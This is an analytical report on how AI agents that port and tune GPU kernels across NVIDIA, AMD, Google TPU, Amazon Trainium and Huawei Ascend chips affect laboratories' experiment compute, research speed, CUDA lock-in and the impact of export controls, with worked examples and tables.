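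### Why a faster kernel adds less than its speedup

Agents' results usually come as speedups of single kernels. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, converts these into the speedup of a whole program:

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Here *p* is the share of the time that the kernel takes, and *s* is the kernel's speedup. If a kernel takes 20% of a training step and an agent makes it twice as fast, the step takes 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 of its former time, so training is 11% faster. Even if the kernel took no time, the gain would be only 25%.

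The effect on the whole laboratory is even smaller. In the example with the idle chips, an 11% speedup on the 5,000 new chips raises their contribution from 1,500 to about 1,667 full chips. This increases the laboratory's total by 3%, from 5,500 to 5,667. If only half the experiments on those chips use the kernel, the gain is about 1.5%.

Each further doubling of the kernel's speed helps less. After the first doubling, the kernel takes only 11% of the step, so a second doubling makes training 6% faster. Google had already tuned its Gemini training program well, and AlphaEvolve's faster matrix multiplication cut training time by 1%.

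A new port usually has many slow kernels, so agents can add much more compute to it. If slow kernels take 80% of a step and an agent makes all of them four times as fast, the step takes 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 of its original time, and training runs 2.5 times as fast. Agents therefore add most of the extra compute early in a port, when they replace the worst kernels.

### The chips that agents use

The experiment compute a port adds stays small only if the agents stop writing and testing kernels. A laboratory that changes its models every week needs new kernels every week, and its agents need chips to test them on.

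Shan and colleagues report that AMD's engineers have enough GPUs for work on single machines but far too few for inference across several machines. An engineer doing multi-machine inference work used to need a couple of machines, but now each of the engineer's agents needs GPUs to test its code, as do the dozens of sub-agents it can start. AMD was adding 2,000 MI355X GPUs in July 2026 and planned to add 6,000 more later that year. Shan and colleagues still expected a shortage, and estimated that AMD's total capacity for its own developers was less than a tenth of NVIDIA's stable capacity for the same purpose.

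A single laboratory would need fewer test chips than AMD, which develops software for many customers, but the number can still be large. Suppose 20 engineers each run 24 agents, and each agent uses an eight-GPU machine a quarter of the time. The agents would occupy 960 GPUs on average, compared with 320 if each engineer had two machines and no agents.

If those 960 GPUs come out of the 5,000 new chips, the gain in experiment compute falls from 37.5% to about 30%. To make up the loss, the agents would have to raise the utilisation of the remaining 4,040 chips from 30% to 37%. That is possible early in a port but becomes harder as the kernels improve.

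A laboratory can reduce this added compute by sharing its test chips among agents, as Meta does with KernelEvolve. Shan and colleagues also recommend simulators for inference on several machines. With a simulator, an agent needs fewer chips to compare settings, but the final checks still need the real hardware.

### Which experiments can move

The formula treats all useful compute as interchangeable, but researchers cannot always move an experiment to whichever chips are free.

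Results from different makers' chips are hard to compare. On Meta's models, the loss differed by up to 0.3% between AMD and NVIDIA GPUs. Suppose a new optimiser lowers the loss by 0.2%. If a laboratory tested the old optimiser on one maker's chips and the new one on the other's, the difference between the chips could hide the improvement or create a false one.

The remedy is to keep each comparison on one type of chip. Testing nine ideas against one baseline takes 10 runs if they are all on the new chips, but 11 if the ideas are split between two types of chip, because each type needs its own baseline. The laboratory also has to rerun any older baselines it wants to keep using.

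Some errors appear only in certain settings, which makes comparisons harder. The fault that lowered DeepSeek-R1's score on AMD GPUs appeared with 64 simultaneous requests and at no other number tested. A researcher who evaluated one model with 64 requests and another with 32 could easily have attributed the lower score to the model itself.

The size of a run also affects how easily it can be moved. Before the final training run, AI companies run experiments at various scales, generate synthetic data and train models that they never release, according to Denain and Wu of the research group Epoch AI. Small experiments are the easiest to move, because a run that fits on one machine needs no tuned network between machines and little protection against failures.

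A single large training run usually uses one type of chip. The chips exchange gradients at every step, so in a mixed run the faster chips would have to wait for the slower ones unless engineers gave the slower ones less work. Adding 5,000 chips of a new type therefore doesn't directly let a lab train a larger model.

A port can indirectly allow a larger training run by moving small experiments off the NVIDIA GPUs. Suppose the laboratory has been using 3,750 of its 10,000 NVIDIA GPUs for small experiments, which amount to the work of 1,500 fully used chips. The 5,000 new chips can take over all of that work. The largest run can then use 10,000 NVIDIA GPUs instead of 6,250, an increase of 60%, although total experiment compute has grown by only 37.5%.

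New kinds of layer are the hardest to port. A researcher who invents one needs a kernel for it on every type of chip that will run the experiment. If agents can write that kernel in an afternoon, the experiment can run on whichever chips are free. If not, the experiment will stay on the chips the researcher knows best, and the new chips will have fewer experiments to run.

### Moving customers instead of experiments

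A lab can also gain experiment compute without porting any training code, by moving inference for its customers to the new chips. Suppose it uses 7,000 NVIDIA GPUs for research and 3,000 to serve customers. Moving all the serving to the new chips would free 3,000 GPUs for research, a 43% increase.

Porting only part of the serving code adds less research compute. Anthropic's three-day port to the MI355X covered only prompt processing. Many companies already process prompts and generate answers on separate machines, passing intermediate results between them. Shan and colleagues estimate that these results take up about 290 megabytes for an 8,192-token prompt to DeepSeek-R1. In principle, AMD GPUs could process the prompts while other chips generate the answers, provided both can use the same intermediate results. If prompt processing took 40% of the serving capacity in the example, moving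 it to AMD GPUs would free 1,200 GPUs and add 17% to research compute.

These gains disappear if customer demand grows enough to use the freed chips. AMD describes Anthropic's new contract as a response to "strong and growing demand for Claude", so some of the new capacity will probably be used to serve customers.

Laboratories also use inference in research, to generate synthetic data, run their own coding agents, and produce answers to be scored in reinforcement learning. A port that can run models but not train them may therefore support experiments directly. Reinforcement learning needs extra care because the chips that generate the answers and the chips that train on them must compute nearly the same probabilities.

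Moving work between chips also takes software that decides what runs where. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes such a system, citing Anthropic's prospectus for its share sale. The system assigns work to Trainium, TPUs, and NVIDIA and AMD GPUs, and Anthropic says it took "years of significant investment to build". According to Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, a summary of an interview with the company's finance chief, Krishna Rao, the system lets Anthropic shift compute between developing models, internal use and serving customers. A laboratory without such software could port its code just as quickly but still have trouble keeping the new chips busy.

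### Anthropic's contracts

Anthropic's contracts show how large a part AMD's chips could play at a leading laboratory. The figures come from Anthropic's *Expanding our Use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services*, AMD, Forlini and the investor site inter.capital:

| Chips | Size | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Trainium2 and Trainium3 | Up to 5 gigawatts | Agreed in April 2026 |
| Google TPUs | Well over 1 gigawatt | Online in 2026 |
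| Google TPUs, through Broadcom | About 3.5 gigawatts | 2027 to 2031 |
| NVIDIA GPUs owned by SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Through 2029 |
| AMD MI455X | Up to 2 gigawatts | First gigawatt starts in the first half of 2027 |

If every contract reached its full size, AMD would supply about 2 of 11.5 gigawatts, or 17%, excluding SpaceX's NVIDIA GPUs. If all the chips delivered the same useful compute per watt, AMD's share would increase Anthropic's capacity by about a fifth, or less with SpaceX's GPUs included. Anthropic already had ports for the other chips on the list, so a new port to AMD affects a minority of its capacity.

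*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, with most of it going to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. If Anthropic divided the AMD chips the same way, more than half would go to research, but it could divide them differently because it can assign each kind of work to the chips that do it best.

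Anthropic's spending also suggests that it resembles the laboratory with a fixed budget more than the one with idle chips. Forlini reports that compute cost Anthropic $5.6 billion in the second quarter, or 48% of its $11.6 billion revenue. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that the share rose to 58% in the third quarter. Anthropic has also committed between $542 billion and $567 billion to future compute and infrastructure. It could have spent the money for AMD's chips on something else, so the gain from the port is the advantage of those chips over the next-best purchase. Anthropic has not published the prices or utilisation needed to calculate that gain.

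If Anthropic had not bought AMD's chips, it might not have found as much compute elsewhere. In its prospectus, Anthropic calls the market for compute "intensely competitive" and warns that its suppliers Amazon, Google and Microsoft could put their own needs first. If they had no more capacity to sell, AMD's chips would add to Anthropic's total compute instead of replacing compute it would have bought from them.

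### Delivery dates and the supply of chips

AMD and Anthropic announced their contract on July 22, 2026, and deployment of the first gigawatt is due to begin five to eleven months later. If a traditional port takes the 6 to 12 months that Anthropic estimates, engineers who started on the day of the announcement might finish before the first racks arrived, or up to seven months after. Agents could therefore save at most seven months on this contract, unless engineers had to wait for samples of the MI455X before they could start.

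Slow deliveries make an early port less valuable. Shan and colleagues report that AMD's Helios racks, which hold 72 MI455X GPUs each, are hard to manufacture. They contain many internal cables that can fail during assembly, and up to 85% of the links between the GPUs and the switches need extra chips to restore the signal.

If the hypothetical laboratory's 5,000 chips arrive evenly over a year instead of all at once, it has an average of 2,500 during that year, and the first year's gain is about 19% instead of 37.5%. If the port is six months late, the laboratory loses only a quarter of that gain, because it has an average of just 1,250 chips during those six months. Finishing the port in three days rather than three months would make little difference at the start of such a delivery.

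Porting code does not increase the number of chips that factories can make. Memory supply is one limit that AMD and NVIDIA share. AMD's MI455X needs 12 stacks of HBM4, the newest kind of high-bandwidth memory, and NVIDIA's Rubin needs 8. AMD also dropped a second tier of memory from the Helios design, and Shan and colleagues attribute this to tight supply. However, the MI455X's main compute chips are made with a newer manufacturing process than those of its competitors, so AMD's production does not compete with theirs for every part.

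A port adds to the world's total compute only if it uses idle chips, raises utilisation, or makes building more chips worthwhile. Building many more would be expensive. Epoch AI notes that spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and that a large acceleration would require dramatic economic changes.

A single laboratory can still gain by taking a larger share of AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI, so a leading laboratory could rent or buy chips from other users. But Epoch AI puts OpenAI's compute at the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 GPUs, and a laboratory of that size would need the equivalent of another 850,000 to add 37.5% under the assumptions of the idle-chip example.

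### From compute to research speed

More compute doesn't speed up research in proportion, because people or AI agents also have to think of the experiments and interpret them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

$$\text{software progress} \propto \text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{R\&D compute}^{0.45}$$

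With labour unchanged, this gives the following results for the hypothetical laboratories:

| Case | Experiment compute | Research speed |
|---|---|---|
| Idle chips put to use | +37.5% | +15% |
| Port eight months earlier, first year | +23% | +10% |
| Port eight months earlier, over four years | +4.8% | +2.1% |
| One kernel on the new chips made twice as fast | +3.0% | +1.4% |
| Two chips with equal useful compute per dollar | None | None |

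The exponents are assumptions, but moderate changes to them make little difference. If labour and compute mattered equally, for example, the idle chips would speed up research by 17% instead of 15%.

In the same model, compute becomes more valuable as agents take over more of the labour. If labour became ten times as productive and compute stayed the same, each additional chip would add about 3.5 times as much progress as before. A laboratory whose agents can write experiments faster than its chips can run them therefore has a stronger reason to port its code.

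### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best public evidence on how much AI has sped up a leading laboratory. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had staff at Anthropic for 11 weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results.

METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate rests partly on an index of benchmark scores, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. That ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the scores. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

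None of this isolates the effect of porting. METR gives no separate figures for the stages of model training, so its figures combine agents' work on kernels and ports with their other work, such as writing experiments and analysing results. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Tadepalli argues that experiment compute probably did grow, because Anthropic has a strong incentive to give researchers more chips to test their ideas if AI makes them more productive. This argument is not based on figures for how Anthropic uses its chips. If labour and R&D compute grew by the same factor, labour would account for 55% of the resulting progress under Greenblatt's model. Applying that share to METR's 80% leaves AI with 44% of the acceleration.

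A port would be hard to classify as a contribution from AI or from compute, because an agent does the work but the result is more compute. An analysis would have to avoid counting the gain twice.

It is also unclear how much a shortage of experiment compute was holding Anthropic back. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. The finding could mean that chips matter less than ideas, or that Anthropic expected to have enough chips.

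Given the dates, AMD's chips are unlikely to have had a large effect on the index. It had been rising faster since October 2025, and Anthropic's co-founder described the MI355X port in July 2026. METR finished its work that October, months before the first gigawatt of MI455X GPUs was due. The MI355X GPUs already in use may have freed some other chips for research, but neither Anthropic nor AMD has published how many MI355X GPUs Anthropic had.

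Agents may have contributed more by improving kernels on the TPUs, Trainium and NVIDIA GPUs that Anthropic already used in large numbers than by porting code to a new type of chip. A 5% rise in utilisation across all of them would add as much compute as a new type of chip that supplied 5% of the existing total. To separate these effects, Anthropic would have to publish the research hours and utilisation for each type of chip, before and after the agents' work.

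## Whether CUDA lock-in weakens, and who can do research as a result

Anthropic ran Claude on three makers' chips before it added AMD's, so it did not depend fully on NVIDIA. Many smaller research groups have only run their code on NVIDIA's GPUs. For them, switching to other chips poses several separate difficulties, and AI agents reduce some much more than others.

### The parts of the lock-in

A model written with PyTorch's standard operators was never tied to NVIDIA, according to Frontier's *AWS TorchNeuron Opens PyTorch to Trainium. NVIDIA’s Hardest Lock-In Survives* (2026). The hard part of switching is what builds up around the model, such as hand-written kernels, serving software, assumptions about communication, tests, and experience with a particular set of machines.

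| Part | What keeps a group with NVIDIA | What agents change |
|---|---|---|
| Existing code | Kernels and build files written for CUDA | A first version takes hours or days |
| Libraries | Years of tuning in cuBLAS, NCCL and others | Agents can fill gaps, but rarely match the best matrix multiplication |
| Skills | Staff know how NVIDIA's chips behave and fail | Agents can write unfamiliar kernel languages, but someone has to judge the result |
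| Tested combinations of features | Other users have already found many of the faults | Little so far, because the tests need many machines |
| Supply and networking | Delivery dates, and NVIDIA's own links and switches | Nothing directly |

Testing combinations of features takes a lot of compute because each optional feature doubles their number. Suppose a program has five features that can be on or off, such as 8-bit arithmetic or a particular way of dividing a model among chips. That makes 32 combinations, or 192 cases with three models and two batch sizes. If each test takes 32 GPUs for an hour, a full round uses 6,144 GPU-hours, or 256 GPUs for a day. An agent may fix a fault in minutes, but the fix is a reason to run the tests again. Other customers have already run many of these cases on NVIDIA hardware in their own work.

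### PyTorch on TPUs and Trainium

Framework support makes existing code easier to port for everyone, whether or not they use agents. Google's first attempt at running PyTorch on its TPUs, PyTorch/XLA, dates from 2020. According to *Introducing TorchTPU* (Simpson, 2026), researchers using PyTorch/XLA had to mark in their code which parts to compile, compilation was slow, and PyTorch could not run operations one at a time, which many people rely on to debug a model.

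Google began TorchTPU in mid-2025 with Meta's PyTorch team to avoid these faults. It supports about 450 of PyTorch's basic operators, including the backward passes that the main kinds of model need. The developers ran the 5,000 most downloaded models from the model-sharing site Hugging Face without adapting them. According to 智东西's *谷歌联手Meta奇袭英伟达，开源TorchTPU，给PyTorch代码搬家* (2026), a Chinese news report, Google says it tested training on up to 8,000 TPUs and reached up to 52% utilisation with the language model Qwen3-8B. The two figures may come from different runs, and Qwen3-8B is a small model of a common design.

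TorchTPU also means that serving new models on TPUs takes less work. The inference frameworks vLLM and SGLang can reuse their PyTorch code on a TPU instead of rebuilding it for JAX, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary*.

Amazon's TorchNeuron takes the same approach for Trainium. In an example by Simpson (2026), in *Introducing TorchNeuron*, the device name is the only change to a short training program. Test results give a better idea of what a larger program would meet. In August 2026, AWS ran PyTorch's own test suite on Trainium and recorded about 154,000 outcomes, of which about 69,000 were skipped tests. Frontier breaks these down:

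| Outcome | Number of tests |
|---|---|
| Ran | About 85,000 |
| Skipped under PyTorch's normal rules | About 30,000 |
| Skipped deliberately for Trainium | About 39,000 |

About 22,000 of the deliberate skips involve operators that have no Trainium version. Frontier warns against reading these numbers as a failure rate for real programs, since many tests cover rare operators and number formats. But a research program is more likely than a commercial one to use them. The beta version also restricts arrays that are mostly zeros, some kinds of attention, and input shapes that change while the program runs.

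Texts differ in length, so the input shapes in language models often change. TorchNeuron recompiles the model for each new shape, so AWS and Hugging Face strongly recommend padding inputs to a fixed size, according to PyTorchKR's *AWS, Trainium을 CUDA처럼 PyTorch 장치로 쓰는 네이티브 백엔드 TorchNeuron 공개* (2026). Suppose three texts have 500, 900 and 1,700 tokens. Padding them all to 2,048 gives 6,144 positions, about half of which hold real text. Padding them to 512, 1,024 and 2,048 instead raises that share to 86%, but TorchNeuron then has to compile three versions of the model.

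Trainium also lacks 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, and AWS states that TorchNeuron runs 64-bit floating-point code in 32 bits. Researchers who need a high-precision reference to measure how much of a difference between two results comes from rounding therefore have to compute it on a CPU or GPU.

Neither project guarantees full speed if developers change only the device name. Simpson notes that a model's shapes, operators and the way it is divided among chips may suit GPUs better than TPUs. EconoTimes' *Google Open-Sources TorchTPU to Expand PyTorch Access to Its AI Chips* (2026) adds that some models may need redesigning or custom kernels.

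Both companies now supply agents for this remaining work. Google has released agents that port programs to TPUs and fix the errors, according to Сизов's *Google приєднався до Amazon у атаці на Nvidia* (2026). AWS (2026) offers instructions that a coding agent can follow to port a Hugging Face model to vLLM on Trainium from start to finish. Agents also helped build the framework support. Amazon Science's *The science behind TorchNeuron, Amazon’s new PyTorch backend for AWS Trainium chips* (2026) credits them with driving the backend's evaluation.

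Сизов reports that Amazon is also contributing code to PyTorch to separate the framework's features from NVIDIA's chips. This could help chipmakers without large software teams, because a new chip would need fewer workarounds.

A group that leaves NVIDIA this way can become dependent on another company. TorchNeuron is open source, but Frontier points out that AWS still owns the chip, the compiler, the runtime and the cloud capacity. Kernels written in NKI run only on Amazon's chips. If agents can port these kernels again, this dependence matters less, but the group still has to find another supplier.

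### AMD's open software

AMD's compiler and most of its kernels are open, while NVIDIA keeps the core of CUDA closed, so outside engineers and their AI agents can fix faults in AMD's software themselves. But the market research firm TBR notes in *AMD Enters the Execution Phase of its Full-stack AI Strategy* that AMD still has to combine other people's fixes into a platform that works reliably.

Shan and colleagues report that their team of about two and a half engineers tests new models on many chips as soon as the models come out. An agent finds the published settings, starts the tests and monitors the machines. If the inference software fails, the agent looks for the cause in the software's source code and proposes a fix. The team has contributed several such fixes to public projects, including two that made the model MiniMax M3 work better on AMD GPUs. They say a team of this size could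 not have worked so fast three to six months earlier.

They conclude that the difficulty of writing and testing software protects NVIDIA less than it did a year ago, because agents partly make up for AMD having fewer engineers. They have therefore become more optimistic about AMD. In their first article on its software, they gave AMD no chance of catching up, but in July 2026 they gave it a "great chance of success", provided it can manufacture its new racks and give its developers enough stable test machines.

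AMD's hardware is also becoming more like NVIDIA's. The MI455X runs threads in groups of 32, as NVIDIA's GPUs do. It also has a simpler arrangement of caches and a unit that copies blocks of data in the background, which the MI350X lacks. Shan and colleagues compare the design to NVIDIA's Hopper generation. Kernels written for older AMD chips need rewriting, but some code ported directly from CUDA may need fewer changes than before. For example, the sum that lost half its inputs on the MI355X would be correct on the MI455X.

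OpenAI is also helping to weaken the lock-in by working with AMD on two programming languages. It uses Triton for research, where engineers need to try ideas quickly, and its own language Gluon where speed matters most. AMD reports that OpenAI's Codex is already good at helping engineers write Triton and is improving at Gluon. The companies are studying how agents could take over more of the work on compilers and communication libraries, though there is much less evidence of agents succeeding there than with single kernels.

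### What the large orders show

Orders for AMD's GPUs look like strong evidence that customers no longer need CUDA. OpenAI has agreed to deploy 6 gigawatts of them, and Anthropic up to 2. Meta has ordered a version of the MI455X, and Microsoft plans to offer the chip in its Azure cloud. Microsoft had dropped AMD after the MI300X, a decision Shan and colleagues attribute to unreliable memory and poor software.

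But the dates and terms of these orders make them weak evidence about agents. OpenAI and AMD announced their agreement in October 2025, nine months before the first account of Claude's work on the MI355X. OpenAI's engineers had also worked with AMD on earlier chips, so the company could expect to port its code even without much help from agents.

AMD has also given OpenAI and Meta a financial reason to buy its chips. They receive AMD shares as they buy more chips and as AMD's share price rises. Shan and colleagues estimate that the shares could be worth up to 105% of what the customer pays for the chips. To receive all of them, the customer must buy enough chips and AMD's share price must reach $600.

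Suppose a customer buys $10 billion of AMD chips. It could receive shares worth up to $10.5 billion, but even $4 billion in shares would reduce the net cost of the chips to $6 billion. At that price, an AMD chip running at 24% utilisation would provide as much useful compute per dollar as an equally powerful NVIDIA chip with the same list price running at 40%. The customer could therefore get more useful compute per dollar from AMD even if AMD's software were much worse.

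The shares do not make up for low utilisation if the customer is short of power. If two data centres draw the same power and their chips have the same peak rate per watt, the one running at 24% utilisation does 40% less work than the one running at 40%, whatever the chips cost. A company that commits gigawatts of power to AMD chips must therefore either expect reasonable performance from them or have power to spare.

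The other orders also don't independently show confidence in AMD's software. Shan and colleagues believe OpenAI will be the main user of Microsoft's MI455X racks. AMD has agreed to invest in Anthropic, although TBR notes that NVIDIA also combines investments with commitments to use its chips. Most of Meta's order is for a special version with half the computing silicon and half the memory stacks, which suits recommendation models. According to Shan and colleagues, Meta's language-model group, TBD Lab, has no interest in it.

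TBR judges that the orders make AMD a credible second source but do not yet prove that customers will use it as their main platform for many kinds of work. Repeat orders from customers who pay full price would be better evidence.

### CUDA work gets cheaper too

Agents also write kernels for NVIDIA's GPUs, usually with more success because the models have seen more CUDA code. But even if agents speed up work on every chip by the same factor, researchers spend fewer extra days waiting for a kernel on a non-NVIDIA chip, and they care about those days rather than the ratio.

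Suppose a new kind of layer takes an engineer 20 working days to make fast on an NVIDIA GPU and 50 on an AMD one. If agents make both jobs ten times as fast, the NVIDIA job takes 2 days and the AMD job takes 5. The AMD job still takes two and a half times as long, but the extra time has fallen from 30 days to 3. Many groups would accept a three-day delay to use cheaper or more plentiful chips.

NVIDIA's users can spend the time AI saves them on further tuning, so its software may stay faster. That lead is limited for any one kernel, because no kernel can exceed the chip's peak speed. It lasts longer where new models keep requiring new tuning, and where the work spans many machines.

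### Where NVIDIA is still ahead

Shan and colleagues argue that NVIDIA's advantage has moved from single machines to distributed systems. Their main example is inference for mixture-of-experts models. DeepSeek-R1 has 256 experts in each such layer. Spreading them over 64 GPUs instead of eight reduces the number on each GPU from 32 to four, which leaves more memory for users' requests and lets each expert process more text at a time. NVIDIA reports that spreading experts in this way produced up to 2.28 times as many tokens per GPU on a related model.

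The benefit depends on several pieces of software that together send text over the network to the right experts and back, balance the load, and move intermediate results between the machines that process prompts and those that generate answers. Open software for NVIDIA's GPUs has combined these methods since early 2024. AMD's first public settings for the combination appeared in January 2026.

On AMD's chips, features that work separately still fail in some combinations:

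| Combination on AMD GPUs | What happened |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, with separate machines for prompts and answers | More than 95% on the GSM8K maths test |
| The same, with requests also divided among GPUs for attention | Close to 0% until a repair in March 2026 |
| Kimi, with both attention and experts divided among eight GPUs | Left out of the tests after a memory fault |
| Kimi, with experts spread over 16 GPUs and 4-bit weights | Writes answers only with a standard speed-up turned off |

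AMD has since shown that some combinations work, including one for DeepSeek-V4 that it tests every night. Shan and colleagues complain that nobody can assume a combination will work on the next model. Support for the newest chip was further behind, and in July 2026 no public software could spread a model's experts across many MI455X GPUs. Five or six engineers were responsible for most of the communication software AMD needed to do this.

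More agents would not fully solve the problem, because AMD is short of machines to test on. Its vLLM team had been adding tests that keep faulty changes out of the software, until managers moved some of its machines to other work. Tests for AMD's own network cards in the system that most companies use to manage inference had not started.

These examples all concern inference, so they make moving training look harder than it is. Meta and Zyphra have trained on large numbers of AMD GPUs, though with specialists who repaired the network software themselves. But reinforcement learning needs both training and inference, so slow or faulty inference would still hold research back.

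NVIDIA does not always defend this advantage. In June 2026 it accepted AMD's code into NIXL, its open library for moving intermediate results between machines. AMD had previously maintained its own copy. But AMD's communication library is based on NVIDIA's NCCL, and in 2025 NVIDIA refused to help AMD adapt it to changes in NCCL.

NVIDIA's revenue is not a reliable measure of lock-in, because it can rise while the company loses market share. Shan and colleagues expect revenue to keep growing massively even if AMD gains share. Suppose customers spend $200 billion a year on accelerators and NVIDIA receives 90% of it, or $180 billion. If spending doubles and NVIDIA's share falls to 75%, its revenue rises to $300 billion. Sales figures also leave out the TPUs that Google uses itself, and a company with a working port may keep buying NVIDIA's chips because they arrive sooner. A better measure would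 be the share of research hours that laboratories run on each maker's chips, but laboratories do not publish this.

### What four kinds of research group need

Cheaper porting helps a research group only if it has non-NVIDIA chips to move to, hardware on which AI agents can test the code, a model capable enough to do the porting, and people who can tell whether the ported code is correct.

| Group | Chips | Test hardware | Models | People |
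|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory | Large orders from several makers | Hundreds of chips, sometimes before release | Its own | Specialists in kernels, compilers and networks |
| Start-up | Rented | Rented by the hour | Commercial or open | A few engineers, sometimes with the chip maker's help |
| University group | A small cluster, plus grants | The same chips as its experiments | Commercial or open | Often a few students |
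| Chinese laboratory | Domestic chips, and the imports that the rules allow | The same scarce chips | Strong open models, limited access to American ones | Experienced engineers |

A leading laboratory has all four. OpenAI, for example, had access to MI455X racks for several months before its first deployment, so its engineers and agents could prepare the software. Such a laboratory can benefit from a port even if it never moves an experiment. If the port lets it credibly threaten to buy elsewhere, and NVIDIA responds with a 10% discount, the same budget buys 11% more NVIDIA chips. A small customer has little such bargaining power.

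Start-ups have moved to Trainium, but the public examples so far are of inference. Cartesia, which makes voice models, ran a standard pipeline with few changes to its PyTorch code, but was still writing kernels for the layers where speed matters most. Deepgram, a speech recognition company, processed about 60% more audio per dollar than on its previous GPUs. At that rate, a company that spends $2 million a year on serving would save $750,000, which it could spend on research.

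EconoTimes' *Amazon Plans TorchNeuron Beta to Bring PyTorch to Trainium Chips* (2026) reports that Deepgram's gain followed months of tuning. It did not come from just changing the device name. Deepgram had help from AWS, and a chip maker has good reason to help a customer whose results it can advertise, but it cannot do the same for every start-up. Shan and colleagues' small team also had advantages that many start-ups lack, including direct access to many kinds of machine and advice from vLLM's developers.

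### Universities and free chips

For a university group, the greatest benefit may be free access to chips. Google's TPU Research Cloud gives researchers free time on TPUs. Amazon's Build on Trainium programme, announced in November 2024, set aside $110 million in credits for university research. AMD gives selected academic researchers remote access to its GPUs. These programmes existed before agents could do much porting, but a group that knew only CUDA had to spend part of its time on each grant learning a new system.

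Suppose a group has eight NVIDIA GPUs running at 40% utilisation, equivalent to 3.2 fully used chips. It receives a three-month grant of 32 TPUs with the same peak throughput per chip. If porting the code takes three months, the grant adds nothing. If an agent ports it in a week and the port reaches only 20% utilisation, the TPUs add the equivalent of 6.4 fully used chips for the remaining 12 weeks, tripling the group's usual compute. The group gives up no NVIDIA chips to get the TPUs, so it is in the same position as the laboratory with idle chips.

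The agent itself is affordable. When Sun and colleagues used one to port research projects to a TPU, the tokens cost about $10 per project. A group that gets its chips through a grant does need to check that its software supports them. For example, TorchNeuron works on Trainium2 and Trainium3, but not on the first-generation Trainium.

Test hardware is a smaller problem for a university than for AMD, because most student projects fit on a few chips. An agent can also use a simulator to find wrong values before the grant begins. In April, AWS (2026) introduced an experimental simulator that lets developers work on Trainium kernels using an ordinary processor, and a later version can also simulate some exchanges between chips. The agent still needs the real chip to measure speed, and AWS (2026) says that its agent tools for debugging and profiling need Amazon's hardware too.

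People who can judge the result are likely to be the scarcest resource. For example, an October 2026 update to AWS's kernel library changed the default 8-bit format of a matrix multiplication and its backward pass. The new format keeps one more bit of precision, but its largest number is 448 instead of 57,344. AWS warns that the change alters the results without raising an error. A laboratory that repeats its checks after every update would notice, but a student who updated the library halfway through a project might compare experiments from before and after the update and publish the difference as a finding.

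Easier porting therefore widens access to experiments more than to reliable results. Universities could reduce the difference by sharing reference outputs and tests for common models, instead of each group developing its own. Even then, free chips would not let a university train a model as large as those at leading laboratories.

### Porting and export controls

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and has changed the rules several times. The restrictions depend on a chip's performance rather than its maker, so porting code from NVIDIA to AMD chips does little to avoid them. Porting to chips made in China, such as Huawei's Ascend, matters more.

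The export controls have been effective partly because of software. A Chinese laboratory that loses access to NVIDIA's chips also loses the use of much of its CUDA code. If its engineers need a year to adapt to Ascend, the controls delay its research by a year, on top of reducing its computing power. An agent that ported the code in a month would remove most of that delay. China also has several smaller chip makers, and agents could make it practical to use whichever chips are available. In *KernelGenBench*, Claude Code wrote correct kernels for most operators on chips from three of these companies.

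Experience with Huawei's Ascend chips suggests that software was an obstacle, but not the only one. Huawei reported in May 2025 that it had trained a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 Ascend chips, at 30% utilisation. Huawei knew the chip better than anyone, and did the work before agents were good at porting. But the Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had failed to complete a training run on Ascend, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and had gone back to NVIDIA for training. The newspaper attributed the failure to unstable chips, slow links between them, and software weaker than NVIDIA's. Agents can improve the software and perhaps work around some of the instability, but they cannot make the links faster.

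The main counterargument is that the number and quality of chips limit Chinese laboratories more than software does. Huawei's leading training chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, had a peak of roughly 800 TFLOP/s in a 16-bit format, about a third of the B200's. Chinese chipmakers also have limited access to the most advanced factories. In December 2024 the United States extended its export controls to high-bandwidth memory, which every large training chip needs.

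A hypothetical laboratory shows how the two limits interact. It has 20,000 domestic chips, each with a third of the peak rate of an American rival's chips. The table counts its compute in the rival's chips at full utilisation:

| Case | Domestic chips | Utilisation | Equivalent in full rival chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor port | 20,000 | 15% | 1,000 |
| Agents improve the port | 20,000 | 30% | 2,000 |
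| Twice the chips, with the poor port | 40,000 | 15% | 2,000 |
| Twice the chips and the better port | 40,000 | 30% | 4,000 |

If the rival has 200,000 chips at 40% utilisation, that is equivalent to 80,000 chips at full utilisation. The better port reduces the rival's lead from 80 times to 40 times. It helps the Chinese laboratory as much as doubling its chip supply would, but still leaves it far behind. The gain is also hard to repeat, because utilisation can hardly double again from 30%, whereas factories can keep increasing their output.

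In the longer term, better software could also increase the supply of chips. More laboratories would buy Ascend chips if their code ran well on them, and the sales would help pay for better chips and larger factories. The pace would depend on manufacturing equipment and memory, which kernel-writing agents do not provide.

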